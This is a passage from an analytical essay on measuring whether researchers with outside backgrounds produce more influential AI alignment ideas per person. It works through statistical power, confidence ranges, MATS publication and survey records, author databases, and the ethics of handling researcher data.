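| Researchers sampled, out of 600 | Error in the outsiders' share | Factor for the 95% range of *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12 points | 2.9 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 2.7 |
| 200 | ±5 points | 2.5 |
| All 600 | None | 2.4 |

Going from 200 people to all 600 would triple the work but barely narrow the range. After the first 100 or 200 researchers, lengthening the list of ideas would be a better use of time.

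The smaller the difference, the longer the list has to be to detect it. A study has 80% power if it would detect a real difference four times out of five. The next table assumes equal numbers of outsiders and insiders and uses the usual 95% confidence level.

| True *R* | Ideas needed for 80% power | Chance of detection with 20 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | About 200 | 14% |
| 2 | About 75 | 31% |
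| 3 | About 35 | 57% |

Even if outsiders were twice as productive, a historian studying 20 ideas would miss the difference about seven times out of ten. The difference is even harder to detect when the groups are very unequal in size. If outsiders were only 10% of researchers, the historian would need about 110 ideas to detect it.

Alignment may not have the 75 influential ideas the study needs. When advertising its summer 2026 programme, MATS credited its fellows with more than 150 papers and an h-index of 37, meaning 37 of the papers have at least 37 citations each. If the threshold for influence were 37 citations, the field's largest training programme would supply about half of the 75. A lower threshold would produce a longer list, but it would measure something closer to ordinary productivity.

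Prolific people raise the required number further. The formula treats ideas as independent, but if one outsider had five of the 12, all five depended on her entering the field. To allow for this, the study can replace 1/*K* for each group with the sum of the squares of its members' idea counts, divided by *K*². For the outsiders, that is (5² + 7 × 1²) / 12², or 0.22, instead of 0.08. The factor for *R* rises from 2.4 to 3.2, so the range around the estimate of 3.5 becomes 1.1 to 11. Leaving out the outsider with five ideas would lower the estimate to 2.0.

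If everyone on the list had exactly three ideas, detecting a doubling would take about 225 ideas from 75 people. But contributions to alignment may be uneven. A MATS organiser thought it plausible that the top one to five scholars in the summer 2023 cohort accounted for most of its impact.

### What a rough base rate can already show

Someone who can't run the study could still set limits on the base rate and calculate the resulting range for *R*. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders had 60% of the influential ideas and everyone agrees that they make up between 20% and 50% of researchers. *R* is then odds of 1.5 divided by odds of between 0.25 and 1, which gives a range of 1.5 to 6.

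This range doesn't account for chance in how many ideas came from each group, so although it is entirely above 1, it doesn't establish that outsiders are ahead. With only 20 ideas, chance could divide the lower end by 2.4 and multiply the upper end by 2.4, widening the range to 0.6 to 15. With 100 ideas, 60 of them from outsiders, the factor is only 1.5 and the range is about 1 to 9.

The calculation can also be reversed to find how small outsiders' share of researchers must be for the whole 95% range to be above 1. If 12 of 20 ideas came from outsiders, that share must be less than about 38%. A historian who could show this would have fair evidence that outsiders produced more ideas per person than other researchers, though the evidence would be weaker if a few prolific people produced many of the ideas.

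If a sample of 200 put the share between 25% and 35%, the range for *R* would narrow from 1.5–6 to 2.8–4.5, before allowing for chance variation in the ideas. Looking up the CVs would take a few weeks.

### The records MATS already has

The easiest way to start would be to use MATS's existing records. Its analysts have used anonymous identifiers to link applications to later publications and mentors' ratings. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* describes a tracker with 584 entries that records fellows' papers and citations. The results by cohort cover 382 fellows, of whom 215 (56%) had at least one publication.

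The other 202 entries are probably mostly duplicates. Cohort numbers ending in .1 appear to be extension phases, and the analysis counts people who took part in several cohorts only once, under the latest. If all 179 people listed under extensions also have an entry for the main phase, those duplicates account for most of the 202. Dividing by 584 would understate how often fellows publish.

The next table compares the tracker with what respondents told MATS in its alumni survey of late 2025.

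| Cohort | Fellows in tracker | With a publication | Survey respondents | Reported a publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 26 | 54% | 6 | 100% |
| 5.1 | 25 | 76% | 4 | 100% |
| 6.0 | 42 | 62% | 11 | 64% |
| 6.1 | 33 | 94% | 12 | 83% |
| 7.0 | 27 | 70% | 10 | 70% |
| 7.1 | 46 | 80% | 20 | 75% |
| 8.0 | 21 | 48% | 15 | 40% |
| 8.1 | 75 | 63% | 18 | 33% |
| 9.0 | 87 | 14% | None | None |

The figure for cohort 9.0 is low mostly because its fellows had had only about six months to publish. Any comparison of disciplines should therefore stay within a single cohort.

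MATS tested whether application data could predict which fellows went on to publish. It used degree level, coding test results, self-reported skills and, for later cohorts, reviewers' scores, but not field of degree. In the four cohorts tested, the models had a 72–78% chance of ranking a fellow who published above one who didn't. These figures are probably too high, because MATS tested each model on the same people it had used to build it.

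Mentors' ratings are harder to predict. MATS estimated that applications explain 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in these ratings, based on samples of only 57, 67 and 55 people. The accompanying text gives the total as under 25%, which two of the three figures contradict. In samples this small, unrelated features can appear predictive by chance. Five such features would explain about 9% of the variation among 57 people, so the 8% figure may be due to chance alone.

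Most of the variation is therefore unexplained. Much of it probably comes from the project, the match between fellow and mentor, and chance, so field of degree wouldn't necessarily explain it.

Adding field of degree would still be worthwhile. If 30% of the 382 fellows were outsiders, MATS could compare the two groups' publication rates to within about ±11 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large gap, such as 45% against 65%, but not a small one. MATS also has the applications of people it rejected, so it could report how many physicists applied, got in and later published. Nobody has published such figures for any alignment programme, and they would show whether outsiders must meet a higher standard.

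The results would not show who has influential ideas. The tracker counts papers, but alumni who answered an earlier MATS survey in 2024 were more likely to have published a LessWrong post than any other kind of work. A theorist who posts good work there could look unproductive in the tracker. The results also would not give a base rate for the whole field, because they cover only people who applied to one programme.

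Mentors' ratings have a different weakness. Mentors score fellows on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but MATS found that a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation in the scores. Mentors usually know what their fellows studied, so a mentor who expects physicists to be clever could give them higher scores on all four qualities.

The choice of outcome could decide which group appears to do better. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts between mentors' ratings and reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans. The correlations between plan scores and having published were 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04. Because these measures are only weakly correlated, an analyst could probably find one that favours physicists. MATS should choose its main outcome before adding data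 on fellows' degrees.

The alumni survey is less useful, because successful alumni were more likely to answer it. This bias looks fairly small for publications. In cohorts 5.0 to 7.1, about 78% of respondents reported a publication, compared with 73% of fellows in the tracker. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because papers had several more months to appear in the tracker and the survey analysis counts blank answers as "no". The cohorts also have too few respondents to estimate rates by discipline. Cohort 5.1, for example, had only four.

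In the 2024 survey, 46% of alumni responded, and 68% of those had published alignment research. The rate among all alumni would be 31% if none of the nonrespondents had published and 85% if all of them had. The true rate is presumably well inside those limits, but without assumptions about the nonrespondents, only an enormous difference between outsiders and insiders would be detectable.

### Author databases and a standard question

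Software could classify far more people than two coders can. *Adapting to LLMs* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, to sort 7,106 researchers into insiders who build language models and outsiders who apply them in fields such as medicine. A similar study of alignment could classify authors by what they published before their first alignment paper. It would cost very little per person and would include published researchers who later left the field.

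The main weakness of classifying researchers automatically by their publications is that many had published nothing before they joined the field. Software may also merge two people with the same name, so a machine-learning engineer could be credited with a chemist's papers. A sensible compromise would be to classify everyone automatically, have two human coders check a random sample of 200, and use the error rate in that sample to correct the total.

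Future surveys could also ask what people studied. If the 125 or so researchers who answered Berg and colleagues' survey had been a random sample of 600, this question would have measured a 30% share of outsiders to within about 7 percentage points. They were volunteers, so the real error could be much larger. Still, if every survey used the same wording, the results could at least show whether the mix of volunteers was changing.

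Someone could also email McAleese's 67 organisations and ask how many of their technical staff have their highest degree in each field. The organisations could reply with totals, so nobody would have to share a CV. This would miss independent researchers and people who have left, and some companies would probably refuse. But it might take only a week, and it would produce a better base rate for employed researchers than anything now available.

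Any study that handles individual records needs an ethics review, even if it uses public CVs. O'Donovan and colleagues obtained clearance from their university department, and the study of PhD careers needed approval from all three universities and published only anonymised data. Removing names may not be enough in a field this small, because the only philosopher in a cohort of 26 is easy to recognise. The safest course is to publish totals for broad groups and combine any group of fewer than about ten people with another. This matters particularly for people who left alignment after a difficult year, because future employers could see a public table of who tried and produced nothing.
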